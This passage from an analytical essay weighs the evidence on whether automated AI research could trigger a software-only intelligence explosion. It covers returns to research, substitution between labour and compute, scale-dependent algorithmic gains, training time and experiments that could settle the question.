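Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments, including one to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, then compare the gains from changing each. If data accounted for most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though this conclusion is uncertain because AI might also learn to produce the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to automate the supply of data for later training.

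Their other proposals, which concern computing power, include randomly assigning compute budgets and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A full test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run it. Ho and Whitfill also suggest a cheaper study of the historical record, to see whether advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of computing power or repeatedly from the same people. They think researchers would learn more from experiments than from more modelling, though they don't expect experiments to settle the question completely.

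### What companies could publish

The data that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish would improve both parts of the calculation:

| What analysts need | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| Growth in research staff | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
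| Growth in experimental compute | Spending by area of research, over time |
| Growth in AI research labour | Spending on inference for research, over time |
| Growth in total research effort | Yearly research spending, with an index of what the company pays for its inputs |

The price index is necessary because chips get cheaper while salaries generally don't. Without one, an analyst can't tell how much of a rise in spending went on extra research, and no existing index covers both chips and salaries.

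*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far companies have automated research and what follows from it. Four of them would help estimate r, though they weren't designed for that: yearly improvements in compute efficiency, the number of researchers, how compute is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on compute. The paper calls for efficiency figures for both training and inference, so that analysts wouldn't have to use one as a stand-in for the other. Its count of researchers leaves out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models.

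Chan and colleagues consider the last three of these relatively easy for companies to track. Efficiency is harder, because an accurate estimate may require training extra models that the company will never release, but it is also the most valuable figure according to Tadepalli's analysis. Compute's share of spending would be easier to get, but it would narrow the estimate of r very little, because the result changes little across Ho and Whitfill's range.

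Companies may resist because some of the figures would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies and reduce the problem of ideas spreading between companies. But they would also make it harder to notice if one company's progress began to accelerate.

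Some of the measures could also mislead if used alone. A company might keep hiring researchers as automation advances, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. The computing power needed to score 50 per cent on a benchmark could fall every year while the best model stayed at 75 per cent. An estimate of r based on that benchmark would look high even though AI had stopped becoming more capable.

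### Whether barriers to automation matter more

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay questioned whether their experiments would reveal much beyond what ordinary machine-learning research already covers. He would rather study the real tasks that AI must take over and the obstacles to doing so. For instance, current systems need far more examples than people do, and they may not cope well with unfamiliar problems or keep learning while in use. Some research tasks may also have few recorded examples of people doing them. Progress on these obstacles would show whether full automation is getting closer.

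OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' output in August. Someone who doubts that AI will soon do all of AI research would learn more from tracking these figures over the next few years than from a better estimate of r.

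For someone who already expects full automation, the priorities are reversed, because progress could still slow down after every barrier is gone. Tadepalli's definition requires both kinds of evidence, but in his simulations efficiency is the condition more likely to fail. That is a reason to measure efficiency first, unless the remaining tasks turn out to be much harder to automate than expected from how long they take people.

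## The second dispute: whether research can speed up without more computing power

No estimate of r, the returns to research, comes from a period when computing power was constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months. A software-only explosion would have to happen without that growth, and researchers disagree about whether a very large supply of AI labour could make up for its absence.

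### Which computing power stays fixed

Researchers differ over which kind of computing power (training, experimental or inference) they hold fixed:

| Model | What it holds fixed | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson's r test | The company's total | Chips can move between training models and running them; the basic equation leaves out experiments |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | The total, including compute for experiments | AI labour grows in proportion to software |
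| Tadepalli's task model | Inference compute | Training and experiments are absent |
| AI Futures Project's taste-only condition | Experimental compute | Better judgment gets more out of each experiment |
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | Training compute | Experimental and inference compute count as research effort, along with staff |

Holding total computing power fixed still allows research computing power to rise, because a company can serve fewer customers and give the freed chips to its researchers. The increase is limited to the chips that were serving customers.

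### How labour and computing power combine

Sceptics point out that AI research is experimental. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. Better researchers can design better experiments and abandon bad ones early, but eventually they will get all they can out of each chip. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

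Economists describe this kind of dependence with a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function:

R = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or artificial) and w is the weight on computing power. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how easily one research task can replace another. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^w · L^(1−w).

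With equal weights and K fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which is 2 in the first column and about 5 in the second. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. If σ is above 1, fixed computing power hardly matters once labour is abundant.

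Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would allow explosive growth. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, and they hold all three kinds of computing power fixed. In the notation of the growth equation, where r is λ/β, their conditions are:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β must be below 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |
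| σ equal to 1 | (1 − w) · r must be above 1 |
| σ above 1 | r must be above 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition implausible, because if it held, a human research team of constant size would already produce an explosion. So under their definition, a σ even slightly below 1 practically rules out an explosion. But these are conditions for the long run. If σ is 0.9 and the weights are equal, research effort can't exceed 512 times its present level, and a company could fit years of progress into months well before reaching that limit.

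### What the companies' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If computing power can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. If it can't, the amount per employee should hardly change.

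The first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it by more than the change in price, which suggests that they could easily substitute computing power for labor.

The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. A small experiment may not show what will work in a very large model, so useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by training compute to get the number of "near-frontier" experiments a company can run. They multiply the result by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run one-thousandth the size is just as informative, the constant is 1,000.

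This adjustment reverses the price trend. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, so the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

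The two estimates are too far apart for ordinary statistical error to explain. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. This counts in favour of the second version, unless both are wrong.

The data are poor because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to be about changes in that number. They warn that this estimate in particular could be "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's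 very close fit to the data isn't reassuring.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The prices are partly guesses too. Whitfill and Wu took average pay from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and estimated the rest from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. For computing power, they used the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. The method also assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price, which isn't true of a company that can't find enough good researchers or gets a discount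 for buying chips in bulk.

When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept here because the estimate moved from above the threshold of 1 to below it. The new estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it doesn't establish that the inputs are complements either.

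Better algorithms also complicate the estimate, because they let each chip do more useful work. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing power and companies use 380 times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2.58. But if algorithms have also made each unit of computing power ten times as useful in experiments, the effective price ratio has risen 100-fold and effective use per employee 3,800-fold, so σ is 1.8. The correction brings the estimate closer to 1, though still above it.

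### The comparison with manufacturing

Epoch AI had earlier used a value of σ taken from other parts of the economy. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reconstructs the argument as a claim that, with σ at about 0.7, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

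The factory studies behind these estimates cover a narrow range, though. Their ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could be cleverer and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. On that guess, better researchers would be enough to reach Epoch AI's speed limit, even if the company didn't add any more of them.

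Davidson also points out that substitution is usually easier in the long run, because firms find production methods that suit the inputs they have. He thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could rely on smaller experiments, improve the tools around a model, or collect better data, and progress would continue if any one of these needed little computing power. This is a good reason to distrust a single σ for all AI research. But the reorganisation may take longer than he thinks, because researchers may need large experiments to find out which small ones are reliable.

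His own preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1 and a speed limit of at least 32 times. He chose this range largely because he judged lower speed limits implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, which is close to choosing σ to fit the expected answer.

Davidson writes that the choice of ρ within this range makes little difference until AI labour is more than a thousand times the human contribution. But at a thousand times, his formula makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. The test of ten years' progress in one year requires software to improve at 20 times its recent pace, so the choice of ρ can decide whether a company passes. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

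### The company with an abacus

A low σ gives absurd results over large changes in computing power. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, an AI company with today's researchers and an abacus would make its research only about five times as fast by replacing the abacus with a modern data centre. The formula treats chips and people alike, so a company with a data centre and one slow researcher would also speed up by no more than about five times if it hired the entire staff of OpenAI.

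Something like the abacus case has happened. By one rough estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while labour in leading AI research grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Companies have kept spending heavily on chips. If chips and people were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper.

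One answer is that equal weights describe a company where both inputs are scarce. AI companies today pay very high salaries, and their researchers still ask for more chips, so the assumption is reasonable for them. It would make no sense for a company with almost no computing power, where another researcher would have nothing to work with. This supports the speed limit as a claim about the present, but it doesn't explain the history.

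The best answer is to use the number of near-frontier experiments in place of computing power, as Whitfill and Wu do in their second version. Computing power has grown enormously, but so have the largest training runs, and the number of experiments near that size may have stayed level or fallen. If so, labour and experiments have never been very far out of proportion, and companies have had to buy more and more chips to keep the number of experiments steady.

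Davidson anticipated this answer too. He argues that if near-frontier experiments have become scarcer and progress depends on them, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it did. But his figures cover the whole world, and an individual company may still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. A company that uses half as much computing power for experiments as for its largest training run can do 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, however large the run becomes.

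A low limit on how much research can speed up without more computing power would also imply that AI companies happen to be near that limit now, which would be an odd coincidence. A company whose researchers thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's, and were no better than OpenAI's average employee, would surely make slower progress. Extra speed and talent would therefore have to help up to the present human level and then almost stop helping.

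The abacus example therefore rules out a fixed σ of 0.7 between labour and raw computing power, but it does not rule out the version with near-frontier experiments. Whether extra labour could replace extra chips then depends mostly on how small an experiment can be and still be useful.

### How far to cut r

Researchers have to lower an r estimated while the number of chips was growing before they apply it to a world where that number isn't growing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make the largest reduction. They set σ at 1 and give computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, which reduces r to a third of its former value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63. Even the estimate of 2.00, based on OpenAI's staff and compute and a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency, drops to 0.67.

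Eth and Davidson instead roughly halve their range, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, so the threshold of 1 falls inside it. Davidson and Houlden make two cuts for fixed hardware, which together lower their central value from 4 to 1.7, a reduction of slightly more than half.

The right threshold for r depends on whether better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a developer learns to train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and the original test of r > 1 applies whatever σ is. But if experiments are useful only on models about as capable as the leading one, which keeps improving, better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

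The truth could be in between. Suppose each doubling of AI labour comes with only a fraction of a doubling in the number of useful experiments. With σ at 1 and two-thirds of the weight on experiments, r changes as follows:

| Doublings of experiments for each doubling of AI labour | Multiply r by | Value of r needed before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
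| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ho and Whitfill's cut matches the first row, and Eth and Davidson's halving matches the second. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits the rate of progress, so the requirement is stricter. If experiments grew by half a doubling for each doubling of labour, r would have to be above 2 instead of 1.5.

A company could try to reach the last row by choice. It could stop making its best model more capable for a while and use every software gain to train and run equally capable models with less computing power. This would produce what Ord calls a labour explosion. The company could later use that workforce to develop a more capable model.

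### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Past gains in software efficiency may have depended on growing computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

They started with small models, removing improvements one at a time and measuring how much more computing power the model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total reduction was still less than a factor of 100 when they included published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested.

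They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer, but at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
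| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

In a small training run, the total over the same years might be only about 20-fold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the finding as a steeper scaling law, in which the benefit of a new algorithm keeps growing as training uses more computing power.

Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They let the payoff from larger models and more data change over time, and concluded that such changes had contributed very little to progress. But they analysed published models, and newer models are usually larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms and scale. An experiment can vary algorithms and scale separately, so Gundlach and colleagues have the better evidence on this point.

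Their evidence also has limits. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the gap between them may partly reflect that difference in tuning. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, which leaves out reasoning models.

These results are consistent with software improving on fixed hardware. A company that had owned 2023's computing power since 2012 and made the same discoveries on the same dates would have got the whole 3,360-fold gain, but most of it in one jump when the Transformer arrived in 2017. Over the next six years it would have gained only about tenfold more, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Real companies saw steadier progress because each larger training run got more out of an invention they already had.

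Measured progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. The series seems to gain about 63 per cent in algorithmic efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at twofold. An analyst who uses the first figure to estimate r credits researchers with gains that came from buying chips. Using the 1.5-fold rate instead of the usual threefold one would cut r by about two-thirds, before allowing for experiments. Six years dominated by one design are weak evidence for a forecast, but the possible error is as large as any in the dispute over research effort.

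Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula. In the usual model, capability is C = A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the alternative, C = min(A, T) · T, they help only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. With T fixed at 100, the two models give:

| A | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
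|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Once A passes 100 in the alternative model, an automated research team could keep improving its algorithms indefinitely without making its AI systems any better. Doubling T to 200 would make the improved algorithms useful again, and capability would jump to 40,000 if A had reached 200. The two models give the same results as long as A stays below T, so data from years of rapid growth in computing power might not show which one is right.

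However, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer short of chips has little reason to look for an algorithm it can't run, and no way to check that it works. A company with fixed computing power would look for methods that get more out of the runs it can do, as some university laboratories do now. If so, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale is a poor guide to what a large effort aimed at small runs could achieve. Nobody has made such an effort, so it is unknown how much progress it would make.

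The most valuable methods might still be hard to find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Some may make small models worse, so a researcher limited to small experiments would discard them.

### Training time

New models also take time to train. GovAI puts a training run at three months or more, but in Davidson and Houlden's median case software starts by doubling every 11 days. At that rate, it would double eight times during a three-month training run, and the AI researchers would meanwhile be working with outdated versions of themselves.

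With a fixed set of chips, a company can shorten a training run only by using less computing power. Cutting a run from three months to 11 days means using an eighth as much. Software efficiency would have to double three times to make up for that, which would take about a month at 11 days per doubling.

Training runs would then have to keep getting shorter as progress accelerated, but only slowly. About 4 per cent of each doubling would have to go into shorter runs with Davidson and Houlden's median values, and about 15 per cent if r were 3. That helps explain why having to retrain models barely changed their simulation results.

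This arithmetic assumes that better algorithms can always make up for less computing power. In the model where C = min(A, T) · T, shortening training runs would do far more damage to a company whose algorithms are already so good that improving them adds nothing without more training compute. Cutting that compute to an eighth would reduce capability 64-fold, and no improvement in algorithms could make up the loss. Whether training time is a minor delay or a serious obstacle therefore depends on whether algorithmic progress works equally well at every scale.

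Experiments take time as well, and some have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers a company has.

### Experiments that would help

The randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill and Cunningham and colleagues propose could help to measure σ, but only if the changes in labour or computing power were large. With equal weights, the production function gives these levels of output for a team, relative to normal:

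| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Ten times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| A tenth of the computing power | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Doubling a team's labour would reveal almost nothing about σ, because nobody can measure research output precisely enough to tell a 33 per cent gain from a 46 per cent one. Cunningham and colleagues' proposed survey of managers has the same problem, because it also asks about doublings. Even accurate answers would barely distinguish a hard bottleneck from easy substitution.

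Tenfold changes would be much more informative. A company couldn't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as much AI labour. It could also give some teams a tenth of their usual computing power, which would free up chips for everyone else. The trial would have to run for months, because teams that lost most of their chips would need time to find other ways of working. If their output recovered during the trial, that would support Davidson's claim that substitution gets easier once researchers adapt.

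Companies could also compare each new method with the old one in small, medium and large training runs, and record how much computing power the new method saved at each scale. A constant saving would suggest that the method doesn't depend on growing computing power. A saving that rose with scale, as it did for the Transformer, would mean that part of the method's benefit came from larger runs.

Companies probably have some of this information already, because they test ideas at small scale before trying them in an expensive full-size run. Their records would show how often the winner of a small test also won at full size, and how small a test could be before its results became unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had to treat that number as an unknown constant. If it rose as AI got better at designing and interpreting small tests, the supply of useful experiments could grow without more chips.
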